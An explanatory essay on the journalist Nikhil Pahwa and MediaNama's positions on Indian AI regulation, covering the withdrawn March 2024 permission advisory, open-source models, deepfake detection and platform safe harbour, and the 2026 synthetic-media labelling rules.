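# Nikhil Pahwa and MediaNama on AI regulation in India

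## Nikhil Pahwa, MediaNama and the rules he writes about

Nikhil Pahwa is an Indian journalist, entrepreneur and digital rights campaigner. In 2008 he founded MediaNama, a news site that covers India's internet businesses and how the government regulates them, and he still edits it. He became known outside India in 2015 for leading SaveTheInternet, a campaign against letting telecom companies favour some websites over others.

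Pahwa's views on AI regulation are worth knowing mainly because he has argued for more than a decade over the law that India now applies to AI. The government has so far relied largely on law it wrote for websites and social networks, which it has stretched to cover AI. In his CV, Pahwa dates his advocacy on the Information Technology Act, India's main internet statute, to 2011. He has also given evidence three times to Parliament's Standing Committee on Information Technology. The subjects he lists are net neutrality, social media regulation and paid news (coverage that someone has bought but that runs as ordinary journalism), but not AI.

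From 2006 to 2008 Pahwa edited ContentSutra, a site about India's digital media business that later passed to Britain's Guardian Media Group. He started MediaNama on 27 June 2008. He runs its editorial side and also manages profit and loss, business development and hiring, roles that larger newsrooms usually keep separate. *Nikhil Pahwa*, a contributor note on the American law and security site Lawfare, describes him as a technology journalist and digital rights activist. Pahwa's older biography, *About / Contact*, calls him an "entrepreneur, investor, journalist and activist". The current version, *About*, drops "activist" and puts "speaker" first.

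### The net neutrality campaign

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not favour or block particular sites or services, or charge different prices for them. It became a public fight in India in spring 2015, when the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public 20 questions about how to regulate internet services. Few people outside the industry answer such consultations. Pahwa thought TRAI tended to side with the phone companies and that only a mass campaign would change the result, so he called in programmers, lawyers and policy specialists.

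The volunteers launched savetheinternet.in on 11 April. Visitors could use it to send TRAI answers to all 20 questions without drafting a submission from scratch. Then the comedy group All India Bakchod released a video that explained net neutrality and told viewers to visit the site. By 24 April, 1.1 million people had emailed the regulator.

The campaigners had a concrete target in Free Basics, a service Facebook had launched in India that year with the telecom company Reliance, at first under another name. It let people use a selection of sites and apps without paying for data. Facebook argued that people who could not afford a data plan were better off with a few free services than with none. The campaigners answered that making only some sites free would steer poor users towards those sites and put all others at a disadvantage. Both sides claimed to speak for the people not yet online,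 but they disagreed mainly about whether a limited internet would lead those people to the full one or keep them on the limited one.

TRAI held a second consultation, on pricing, in the winter of 2015–16, and Facebook urged its users to write in. In February 2016 the regulator barred telecom companies from charging different prices for data according to its content. Facebook then withdrew Free Basics from India. Asia Society's *Nikhil Pahwa (Class of 2019)* credits the campaign with the shut-down. The campaign deserves some credit, but TRAI also heard from many other parties, and its regulation made the service unlawful.

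Accounts of the campaign's size differ. Asia Society puts participation at "over a million people", and another common figure is 1.2 million signatures. Pahwa's CV lists "over 2 million participants". He may be counting later rounds, since he dates the campaign to both 2015 and 2023, but he gives no breakdown. His CV also gives inconsistent totals for the articles he has written, over 5,000 in one place and over 4,000 in another. The figure of 1.1 million emails in April 2015 is safer because it covers only emails sent to one regulator by a fixed date.

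In his own biographies, Pahwa places his work "at the intersection of the Internet, business, law and civil liberties" and lists the consultations he has joined, at TRAI and at several ministries, which at least shows that he kept using consultation as a method. The biographies do not set out a general philosophy of open access, no gatekeepers and public consultation before any rule, which is a reason not to read one into everything he has written on AI. Other people make the broader claims. In the testimonials that Pahwa reprints in *Media kit*, Shoham Arad, a former director of the TED Fellowship Program, credits him with a "philosophy of One Internet", and Kashish Gupta, a former television anchor, recalls him wanting the internet kept out of any institution's control. He chose to publish those descriptions, so presumably he does not object to them.

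The campaign's volunteers turned it into a permanent body, the Internet Freedom Foundation, on 15 August 2016. Pahwa was one of its eight founders and its chairman until 2018, and was responsible for choosing issues, communications and building coalitions. The foundation has since gone to court over internet shutdowns, facial recognition and platform rules. Most of that litigation began after he left, and the arguments in it are the foundation's rather than his.

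### MediaNama as a venue for policy debate

MediaNama's staff reporters follow ministries, regulators and companies, often down to single clauses in draft rules. *Sunil Abraham and MediaNama*, a 2026 index of the policy analyst Sunil Abraham's appearances on the site, notes its close attention to regulatory processes. The index includes AI coverage such as Kamya Pandey's December 2023 report on a debate about open source AI at a Carnegie India summit, and an April 2025 article on Meta's hopes that Indian privacy and copyright law might attract AI data centres. These articles report the views of the people they cover, which Pahwa does not necessarily share even though his name is on the masthead.

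Readers have to go to Pahwa's signed work for his own opinions. He writes TechNik, a column for the *Economic Times*, and occasional newspaper pieces, such as the *Times of India* article on AI fakery that he summarised in *The real problem with AI fakery* (Pahwa, 2024). He also appears as a guest on other outlets' programmes, such as *AI and Elections*, an episode of The Morning Brief podcast from the same election year.

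MediaNama also holds discussions. Two sessions at #NAMAprivacy, its privacy conference in Bangalore, dealt with AI, and the site published its reports on them on 18 October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. One session covered bias and fairness in algorithms. The other covered recommendation systems and proxy data, which are harmless-looking facts, such as a postcode, that can stand in for sensitive ones. The speakers came from industry and from research groups, including the Centre for Internet and Society and the Vidhi Centre.

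A later event, "Deep Fakes and Democracy" on 17 January 2024, brought a former senior official of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) together with researchers and policy advisers. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to India's democracy but also video KYC* records that Meta and Google supported it. Both companies had a direct stake in how far platforms should answer for deepfakes that users post, which was one of the open questions. Three days later, in *Deepfakes and elections*, Pahwa (2024) drew on two speakers' remarks to argue against threatening platforms with the loss of their legal protection. That conclusion suits the sponsors, but he was defending the protection long before they sponsored anything, since Asia Society's 2019 profile already lists it among his causes. The sponsorship is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it is not evidence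 of whether the argument is right.

### His work on AI and his business interests

Pahwa has lately moved from writing about AI policy towards working with AI. He publishes a newsletter, Reasoned, with the tagline "The world after AI". *Reasoned by Nikhil Pahwa*, a listing on the publishing platform Ghost, shows three posts from the spring of 2026, on why OpenAI was shutting down its video generator Sora (25 March), what AI cannot steal from creators (31 March), and what he learned about AI agents while setting one up (9 April). Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

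Pahwa also teaches. *Artificial Intelligence* lists his five workshop formats, from a basic introduction to a session in which participants build a website, a small game and an app by describing what they want to an AI. His students have included lawyers, journalists and business executives. He also sells private briefings to leadership teams, covering regulation among other topics. He prepared one on AI and classified advertising for a large listed Indian technology company, and another on digital commerce and payments for a large regulated payments company. He names neither client, so readers of MediaNama, which covers payments closely, cannot tell whether a story concerns a company that has paid its editor for advice.

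Two of his other roles are even closer to the subjects he covers. His CV lists him as the founder, since 2025, of Preasy.ai, working on the product and business model. Gevariya's *PReasy*, a page in a software developer's portfolio, shows a tool of that name that uses AI to draft and manage documents for public relations and public affairs. The page does not mention Pahwa, and only the name links the tool to his company. Public affairs means dealing with government on a company's behalf, so the likely customers for such a tool include people who lobby on the rules MediaNama covers.

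He also advises Clairva.ai, a Singapore company. Lorong AI's *The One About Vision-Language Models*, the notice for a talk by Clairva's founders, describes a secure store for video datasets that protects creators' rights and earns them money. Stackforce's *Sunil Nair*, a co-founder's entry on a talent-listing site, describes Clairva as turning the video libraries of studios and creators into licensed training data for AI. Such a company gains if AI developers have to pay for training data, and Pahwa writes about what AI companies take from creators and publishers. His CV does not state whether he holds shares in Clairva or draws a fee, and his current short biography leaves out both companies.

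Pahwa's angel investments are less relevant to AI regulation. They include an electric-vehicle data company, a maker of nutritional gummies and a cosmetics marketplace. The only one related to AI is Zoop, which he describes as "Social Commerce and AI".

### The legal terms

Indian law calls a service that handles other people's content an intermediary. The Information Technology Act's broad definition includes anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on someone else's behalf, and it names telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Facebook is an intermediary for a user's post, but MediaNama is a publisher, not an intermediary, for an article its own reporter wrote. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because the user types the question but the company's model generates the answer.

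Safe harbour is the protection Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries. Suppose someone uploads a video that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud. The shopkeeper can sue the uploader, but Section 79 protects the platform from liability if it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or alter its contents. The platform must also exercise the "due diligence" the government prescribes and take down unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge through a court order or a government notice, so a complaint from the shopkeeper alone does not end the protection.

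A platform that loses safe harbour can be sued or prosecuted under ordinary law like anyone else, though the loss does not in itself make it guilty of anything. This is a serious threat to a company carrying millions of posts a day, and defenders of Section 79 fear that platforms will delete lawful speech to avoid the risk. Critics reply that platforms choose what to promote and earn money from it, so the protection suits them less well than it suits a passive carrier.

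The IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 and has since amended, specify what due diligence means. An intermediary that breaks them can lose its safe harbour. The government can amend them by notification, without a new Act of Parliament, which makes them a quick way to regulate AI. *Meta, X, Google Mandated To Remove Deepfake Content In 3 Hours Now* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that one result is a three-hour deadline for social media platforms to remove unlawful AI-generated content after a valid government or court order. A separate part of the IT Rules covers online news publishers such as MediaNama. The legal news site LiveLaw challenged the rules in the Kerala High Court with lawyers from the Internet Freedom Foundation, and in March 2021 the court barred coercive action against it while the case went on.

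An advisory, which ranks below all of these, tells companies what a ministry expects but has no legal force of its own. Many advisories only repeat duties that already bind the recipient. On 21 October 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told private satellite television channels to follow the broadcasting rules more strictly. It also warned them about AI, as Ghosh (2026) reports in *Govt Warns TV Channels From Using AI To Spread False Information*. Advisories are harder to deal with when they ask for something that no Act or rule contains. A company can refuse, but the same government writes the IT Rules and can argue later that the refusal was a failure of due diligence. MeitY put AI developers in that position in March 2024, when it told them to get government permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users.

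## Government permission for AI models and the question of an AI law

The March 2024 advisory came days after a dispute over Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. In late February, someone asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It answered that he had "been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist", but gave vaguer replies about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, a journalist alerted Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, to the answer about Modi. In less than 12 hours, Chandrasekhar called it a direct violation of the IT Rules and of several provisions of criminal law.

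Chandrasekhar cited Rule 3(1)(b), which requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts to stop its users from posting certain kinds of content, including patently false information. The Wire doubted that Gemini had broken the rule. No user had posted the sentence, and the sentence reported an accusation that people had actually made. Gemini's uneven treatment of the three leaders would have been a better basis for his complaint, but a rule against false information does not cover that. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics.

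A week later the ministry used the same idea in its advisory, which Beebom's *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval; What are the Implications?* (2024) quotes at length. Anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". They had to label the output as possibly wrong, and could use a "consent popup" to make users acknowledge this. Platforms also had to mark synthetic content so that its originator could be found, and to prevent bias and threats to the integrity of elections. The ministry wanted immediate compliance and a report on it within 15 days. It did not publish the advisory, and the news site TechCrunch reported on it from a copy.

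Companies had little warning of the advisory. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, although a ministry blueprint from around the same time mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). On 20 February 2024 Chandrasekhar promised a first draft of AI regulations by June or July. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory that came instead a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

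Chandrasekhar defended the demand by arguing that makers of cars and microprocessors do not sell untested products, and said he saw no reason for AI to go from the lab to the public without guardrails. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, complained that companies released models and then apologised for not testing them enough. On 4 March, after an outcry from developers and investors, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups.

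The permission requirement lasted two weeks. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped it and the status report, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need for New AI Models Rollout*. The replacement kept the labels for unreliable output and the marking of synthetic content, still with immediate effect. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), attributes the change "presumably" to "industry concerns".

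### Pahwa's four questions

Pahwa replied to Chandrasekhar on X on 4 March, in a post that *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval* reprints. He thanked the minister for clarifying, but said it was still unclear how an advisory could be legally binding when it was not an ordinance (a temporary law the government can make while Parliament is not sitting). He also asked how the IT Act supported the advisory, how the advisory excluded start-ups, and what "untested" meant. He said he appreciated the minister's focus on AI safety, and asked for a public consultation.

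The Wire, which wrongly calls Pahwa a lawyer, reports that he also said that morning that digital policy needed to be made and evaluated carefully because 2024 was "the election of Deep Fakes". The archive of his own website has no article about the advisory, so his known case against it is little more than those four questions and the request.

Pahwa's argument is roughly as follows. A ministry can demand permission only if a law gives it the power, and the minister had not shown which law did. Developers could not tell from the text whether they were exempt or which models it covered. The ministry should therefore consult the public before expecting anyone to comply. Pahwa objects here to how the ministry went about requiring permission, not to the requirement as such, and a better-drafted rule could in principle meet all his objections.

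He was right about the legal force of the advisory, and Vaishnaw largely conceded it the same day. According to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*, Vaishnaw said the directives were advice to test a model before launching it, not a "regulatory framework". The advisory's warning of prosecution was less serious than it sounds, because companies already faced penalties for breaching the IT Act and the IT Rules.

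The ministry's best reply is that it was only spelling out the due diligence that those rules require. That reply works only if the rules cover AI models, which Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) doubts. The difficulty is whether AI services such as chatbots count as intermediaries, which the government has still not settled. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, that when an MP asked in mid-2026 whether chatbots are intermediaries and get safe harbour, a junior minister answered that it depends on the service and on what the AI does in it.

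Chandrasekhar also justified permission, labels and consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary asked how the government could insure anyone in a dispute between private parties. The objection is a good one for permission, since nothing in the advisory shielded a company with an approved model from a lawsuit. It applies less to labels and consent, because a user who has clicked through a warning that the answers may be wrong probably has a weaker claim over a wrong answer.

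Pahwa's case on vagueness is stronger than his short question suggests, for a reason he gave four months later. In July 2024, people on X were attacking Meta because its chatbot had produced jokes about Hindu gods. Pahwa (2024), in *About offensive AI outputs*, reported that MediaNama had tried similar requests and sometimes got jokes and sometimes refusals. He explained that a chatbot generates a probable answer afresh each time instead of fetching a joke from a database. The answer depends on the user's wording as well as the chatbot's training, and users can sometimes get around its restrictions through what they type. He concluded that chatbots will never be fully accurate or reliable.

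On Pahwa's account, chatbots have a fault that no amount of testing will remove. If that is so, every chatbot is "unreliable", and the advisory required permission for all of them. "Under-testing", the other half of the phrase, seems to mean still in trials, in which case a company could avoid the requirement by declaring its trials over. *A Tale of Two Advisories*, an analysis on the data protection site datenschutz notizen, calls compliance "near untenable" without definitions. The minister's comparison with cars makes the gap plainer, since a carmaker knows in advance which tests a car must pass. Pahwa's account does give some support to the labels, which tell users about the fault, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

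### Start-ups and speech

The advisory addressed "all intermediaries or platforms", but a minister said in a post that start-ups were exempt. Vaishnaw then said the advisory would apply to social media and not to platforms in healthcare or agriculture. A small company making a general-purpose chatbot was therefore exempt according to the first minister, but Vaishnaw's statement left its status unclear. Indian rules define a "significant" social media intermediary as one with more than five million registered users in India, but the advisory did not refer to that threshold, and the number of registered users is a poor way to classify a newly released model.

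Some of the people the ministers meant to exempt read the advisory literally. Pratik Desai, whose start-up Kisan AI was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, called it "terrible and demotivating" after four years of work. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the American company Abacus.AI, complained that a business would need approval just to run an open model of seven billion parameters, which is small by industry standards. Reddy predicted forms in triplicate and an advantage for established monopolies.

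These were first reactions from people with money at stake, and the requirement did not last long enough to show whether they were right. The worry about small firms is still reasonable. A company of five, unlike Google, cannot employ people to deal with a ministry. Even a start-up with a clear exemption would suffer if it built its product on a large company's model that was waiting for approval. The advisory was not binding, and a minister's post about how the ministry would apply it perhaps carried about as much weight, which would give little reassurance to someone deciding whether to keep investing.

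Pahwa did not raise free speech in his post, but others did, including Apar Gupta, a lawyer who co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation with him. Gupta asked whether a minister accused of spreading political misinformation should control website blocking and other censorship powers. The question had some force because, within a fortnight, a chatbot had repeated an unflattering description of the prime minister, a minister from the governing party had called the answer illegal, and the ministry had then made permission a condition of release. Chandrasekhar was by then standing for Parliament. The advisory did not tell companies to suppress criticism of the government, but a company that wants a ministry's approval has an obvious reason to make its chatbot refuse questions about that ministry's leaders.

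This objection is more serious than any of Pahwa's four because clearer drafting would not remove it. Given his record on internet censorship, he may well share it, but he did not raise it here.

### Guardrails before an election

The best defence of the advisory comes from outside the government, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the engineering institute IIT Madras. CeRAI argued that guardrails were urgent because companies were releasing generative AI tools on a large scale just before a national election. Its *Beyond the AI Advisory* calls the 1 March notice "timely" as an attempt to contain premature releases, biased algorithms and the spread of deepfakes. It also describes the "back and forth" that followed as "unfortunate" and recommends a more consultative, long-term approach.

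CeRAI and Pahwa therefore agreed about the danger and about consultation, but disagreed about whether the ministry could wait. Voting began on 19 April. A proper consultation opened in March would probably not have produced a rule by then, so waiting for one would have left the ministry with nothing new in place if deepfakes had spread widely during the campaign.

Requiring permission for new models was still a poor response to that emergency, because someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice can use software already on their computer. The labels and identifiers were at least aimed at the right problem, although Beebom points out that people can easily remove them from an image. The ministry withdrew the permission requirement a month before voting started.

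Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. Withdrawing the rule was certainly better than defending a bad one for years. But most of the faults that forced the change were visible in the text itself, and publishing a draft for comment would have exposed them before anyone had to worry about complying. Pahwa's request for a consultation therefore looks right, even if the ministry had good reason to act.

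### Open models and the nuclear bomb

Six weeks before the advisory, Pahwa published his fullest statement on the related question of whether developers should release powerful models openly. Anyone can download, run or alter an open-source model, while a company with a proprietary model keeps it on its own servers and sells access. At a MediaNama discussion in June 2023, a participant had said open-sourcing AI was like giving everyone a nuclear bomb. Pahwa (2024) disagreed in *Open Source vs Proprietary AI* because of how much generative AI enables people to do.

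He conceded that open release makes misuse easier and flaws hard to patch, whereas a company can repair a model it controls. But he also saw a risk that closed models concentrate power in a few rich organisations. Outsiders can study an open model for bias, which he thought could reduce unequal performance for marginalised groups. He ended each of his four comparisons with a question, such as how to keep open models from leading to misuse as their capabilities grow, but he concluded that "we need open-source AI" to widen access and to allow tools that commercial developers ignore as unprofitable.

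This partly answers the bomb comparison. Pahwa is right that a bomb has no everyday use, while a language model has thousands, so treating the two alike would sacrifice many benefits. But people who make the comparison are usually thinking of the worst case and of the fact that nobody can recall a model after its release. If a single misuse could be catastrophic, many ordinary benefits might not outweigh it. The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous the most capable open models will become, which Pahwa left as a question.

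His view of open models is also relevant to government permission, though he did not connect the two. When a company runs a closed model, the ministry deals with one applicant. Thousands of users may each put an open model into a product, and under the advisory's wording each of them would have needed approval, which was Reddy's complaint. Anyone who wants open models for the sake of small developers has a reason to oppose such a rule, even if it has a sound legal basis.

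### From guidelines to a possible law

Pahwa does not appear to have said publicly whether India should have a dedicated AI law, rely on its existing laws or leave the matter to sector regulators. In the July 2024 post he predicted that "We will have regulation eventually", without saying whether he wanted it, and said nobody yet knew whether the developer, the user or the person publishing a screenshot should be responsible for an offensive output. His comments on India's AI summit in February 2026 concern adoption, and he evidently does not want the state to keep away from AI. IANS's *AI summit marks transformational moment in India's tech journey* quotes him arguing that such an event, even a badly organised one, makes AI a priority for ministries and state governments and so speeds up its use, as the Digital India programme did for earlier technology.

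The government meanwhile decided, for a time, against a new law. On 5 November 2025, MeitY issued its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which describe AI as a "force multiplier" for India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047. They cover all sectors and, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), combine principles and recommendations with practical guidance for companies and regulators. They point to existing statutes, including the IT Act and the DPDP Act, for problems such as deepfakes and the unauthorised use of data. Amlan Mohanty, one of their lead authors, told the broadcaster DW that India favours "self-regulation and voluntary measures" over the detailed obligations of the European Union's AI Act.

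*India charts its own course on AI regulation*, the DW report (Krishnan, 2025), also includes objections to the guidelines. Pavan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, said that nobody faces legal consequences for ignoring them, and called for a dedicated law to settle liability. Urvashi Aneja of the research firm Digital Futures Lab criticised the guidelines for leaving out job losses, environmental harm and market concentration. Her point about market concentration is close to Pahwa's worry about closed models. Business founders in the same report liked the light-touch approach, and one compared the present stage of AI to the dial-up era of the internet.

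The guidelines are clearer about their legal status than the March 2024 advisory, because they present voluntary measures as voluntary. Officials kept to this voluntary approach for some months. MediaNama reporter Aakriti Bansal (2026) explained in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* that a January 2026 white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser recommended technical controls inside AI systems rather than a standalone law.

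By mid-2026 the ministry was changing its position, and Nadkarni reported in July that officials were signalling a possible AI-specific law. On 9 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said it would begin discussions with different groups and start drafting the law. *India's AI Reckoning*, an opinion piece in Basis Point Insight, addressed one of the gaps Aneja had named, arguing that regulation must protect workers. According to Nadkarni, the law's form, scope and relation to existing statutes were undecided as of mid-August.

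An Act of Parliament would settle Pahwa's first two questions of March 2024, because its force and legal basis would be clear. It could also define an untested model and exempt start-ups. But it could lawfully bring back the requirement for permission before release, and his four questions would then give him no grounds to oppose it. The idea of prior permission has persisted. In the same summer, the ministry sent notices to WhatsApp about a planned username feature, citing the risk of impersonation and fraud, and observers asked whether it was using the threat to safe harbour as a way of approving products before launch.

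Pahwa's request for a public consultation would still apply. When the government withdrew a draft broadcasting bill in 2024, he called the draft "secretive" and objected that the responsible ministry had handled it privately. Krishnan has promised talks with stakeholder groups on the AI law, which could mean an open call for comments on a published draft or a series of meetings with companies.

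## Deepfakes, labels and the liability of platforms

Pahwa had already asked for a public consultation in January 2024, two months before the permission advisory, when he was writing about deepfakes. His *Times of India* article of 3 January began with uses he found exciting, such as bringing iconic film stars back to the screen, having singers perform songs they never sang, and running a political campaign in several languages. But the same software can help fraudsters, spread hatred or fabricate a candidate's statements, and he feared that India was heading for its "Deep Fake Elections".

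Pahwa called the government's recent efforts commendable but saw several difficulties. Intent is hard to judge from a clip, since a satirist or a fact-checker may post the same fake as a propagandist. Watermarks would start an arms race with tools that remove them. End-to-end encryption prevents WhatsApp and Signal from reading messages, and he worried that deepfakes would become a reason to abolish it. He also opposed making platforms liable, because detection will always make mistakes and "no platform can survive the ensuing liability". He proposed instead that platforms have a duty to remove deepfakes on a "best efforts" basis.

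Ministers took a harder line. Chandrasekhar said at the start of the year that India had "woken up earlier" to the danger than other countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. In February 2024, in an answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, the government warned that platforms lose safe harbour if they fail in their duties under the IT Rules. It said these duties included acting quickly on deepfakes.

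Pahwa returned to the subject on 20 January, citing one point from each of two speakers at MediaNama's deepfake event. Gautham Koorma, a machine-learning researcher, had explained why a deepfake becomes much harder to detect after someone posts it on social media. Shivam Shankar Singh, who has worked on election campaigns, had described how rarely politicians suffer consequences for disinformation.

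### Hashes and false alarms

Koorma's point depends on how platforms recognise a file they have seen before. They compute a hash, a short string of characters, from each upload and check it against a list of hashes from known fakes. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one bit produces a completely different one. Social networks transcode, or recompress, the videos they receive, often in several sizes for different phones and connections. These versions look the same to a viewer but contain different data, so their ordinary hashes no longer match the one on the list.

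Perceptual hashing avoids much of this problem because it computes the hash from a picture's appearance. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average. A recompressed copy will differ from the original in only a few squares, and the platform can treat any copy that close as a match. For a video, the platform can do the same with a sample of frames.

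Perceptual hashing has limits. Cropping, mirroring or a large caption can change a copy so much that it no longer matches, and a looser threshold starts to match unrelated pictures. A fake that alters only a speaker's lips may look so much like the genuine recording that the system confuses the two. Most importantly, a perceptual hash can find only copies of something already on the list. Koorma's objection is therefore strong against ordinary hashes and weaker against perceptual ones, but Pahwa is still right that no platform can detect deepfakes with complete accuracy.

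To catch a new deepfake, a platform needs a detector that analyses the video itself. Because deepfakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fakes. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Pahwa's or Koorma's, that users upload 1 million videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, and the detector correctly classifies 99% of each kind. It flags 990 deepfakes, but also 9,990 genuine videos. If the platform deletes everything flagged, it removes about ten genuine videos for every deepfake. If it has people check the flagged videos first, it needs enough staff to review nearly 11,000 of them.

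### From imperfect detection to safe harbour

Pahwa drew this conclusion from Koorma's point: "Holding safe harbor to ransom is thus not the right approach." The inference is too quick. Because detection is imperfect, a law should not punish a platform for every deepfake it misses, but it can require reasonable effort. A doctor who misses a rare disease is not automatically negligent, but one who never examined the patient probably is. Similarly, a law could require a large platform to run a decent detector, staff a complaints desk and act promptly on notices, without holding it liable for the fakes that still get through.

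Pahwa's own "best efforts" duty is a law of this kind. His two articles are consistent if he accepts the duty but objects to the penalty, though he does not say what should happen to a platform that makes no effort. Without some penalty, the duty would be practically voluntary. One option would be a fine proportionate to the failure, which would be less drastic than the loss of safe harbour.

Pahwa's argument is stronger when it rests on false alarms than on missed fakes. A platform that fears losing its safe harbour will set its detector to flag more videos, because missing a fake could expose it to serious liability, while the owner of a wrongly deleted wedding video will probably just complain. The ministry could say that it asked only for reasonable effort, but the platform would still delete too much, because it learns whether its effort was reasonable only when an official or a judge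 decides. The harm depends on how clearly the rule defines reasonable effort and on whether users can get their videos back.

Later that year, Pahwa (2024) wrote about platforms more generally in *The balance of power between users, platforms and the government*, after France had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, and a Brazilian judge had threatened to block X. He argued that illegal activity is typically a small part of the billions of messages platforms carry, and that those who carry speech need protection. But he also wanted users protected from the platforms' "unilateral actions", and he criticised the Indian government for "secretive censorship" under Section 69A of the IT Act, which lets it block content. He asked for unambiguous rules on online speech that would make both platforms and governments accountable, so he evidently does not think safe harbour should let companies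 do as they please.

The other half of the January article is about why the people who make and spread deepfakes go unpunished. Singh had pointed out that the Election Commission's few cases against politicians for disinformation were dropped or withdrawn, and that parties send the commission more complaints than it can handle. Pahwa added that politicians use surrogates, which makes it hard to prove who was responsible. He predicted penalties for platforms that fail to remove deepfakes but none for the people behind them, because "Passing the buck to online platforms is easier".

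He was wrong if he meant that no penalty existed. The IT Act already punished cheating by impersonation through a computer with up to three years in prison. His complaint is more convincing if it was about enforcement, and others have shared it. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas objected to the government's later draft rules on labelling because they would let the "actual offending creator go scot-free". But a prosecution takes months or years, and a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video needs it taken down today. Only the platform can do that, even if it is not to blame. Prosecuting perpetrators would therefore be a good addition to platforms' duties, but it cannot replace them.

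### The labelling rules

The ministry published draft labelling rules on 22 October 2025, as an amendment to the IT Rules. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules* (2025) calls the draft India's "first definitive step" towards regulating generative AI tools under the IT Act. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, the ministry's S. Krishnan said labels let people examine content knowing that AI made it and that it is "not masquerading as the truth". He thought large technology firms had the skill to apply them.

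The ministry notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover synthetically generated information, meaning audio or visual material that someone has created or altered by computer so that it appears real. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists the exclusions, which include good-faith colour correction, noise reduction and translation that does not change the substance.

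Suppose someone uses an online AI tool to make a realistic video of a cricketer dancing and posts it on a large social network. The company that offers the tool must use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, such as intimate images without consent or false documents. If the video is lawful, the company must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata (data stored inside the file), including an identifier that leads back to the company's system. It must not let anyone remove the label or metadata. The social network must ask the user whether the video is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and show a label if it is. If a court or the government orders the network to take the video down as unlawful, it has three hours to comply, down from 36 before the amendment.

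Some of this was an improvement on the draft. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ministry dropped a requirement that the label cover 10% of the content, confined the rules to audio and visual material, and exempted routine editing. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, had commented on the draft and welcomes all three changes in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*. The consultation evidently did some good. But the group also complains that the ministry later added important provisions that nobody outside could comment on.

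No statement by Pahwa on the draft or final rules has come to light, though he may have made one. Large platforms must take "reasonable and proportionate" measures to check what users declare, which is close to the "best efforts" he proposed in his 2024 articles. To that extent, the ministry avoided the demand for perfection he feared, but it kept the penalty he opposed. A large platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act against synthetic content that breaks the rules has failed in its due diligence and can lose safe harbour.

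Lawyers disagree about how the duty to check affects safe harbour. Chandy and Mahesshwari (2025), in *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules*, argued that the draft rules would create a presumption of knowledge. A company that has to scan every upload can hardly plead ignorance of what is there. According to an article on LiveLaw, the final rules partly address this concern, because a platform that removes synthetic content keeps its protection whether a person or an automated detector made the decision. But this covers only content the platform takes down. If a detector rates a video as 60% likely to be fake and the platform leaves it up, a court may still have to decide whether the platform "knew".

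WITNESS's main objection is that the rules depend on detectors that do not work well enough. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025) asked the ministry to withdraw the verification duty because "AI detection is not an exact science". The group's own benchmark found inconsistent results across file types and contexts, with many false positives and false negatives. Pahwa starts from the same premise, but WITNESS offers some evidence for it and draws a more careful conclusion. The group would keep detection as a supplement and require AI developers to mark content when their systems create it, using an open standard that any platform can read. Under the Indian rules, each company can invent its own format, and the identifier shows which company's system the file came from but not what the AI did to it.

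Tech Policy Press gives an example of the harm, a photograph of a protest in Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. A record of the edit would have let viewers verify the genuine picture underneath. Because there was none, they had to rely on detection, and people used the result against the protesters it should have protected. The article concedes that people can strip or forge metadata too, which was Pahwa's objection to watermarks. That is a good argument against relying on labels to stop a determined forger, but a weaker one against labels for everyone else, since most people who post a synthetic video have no reason to remove its label.

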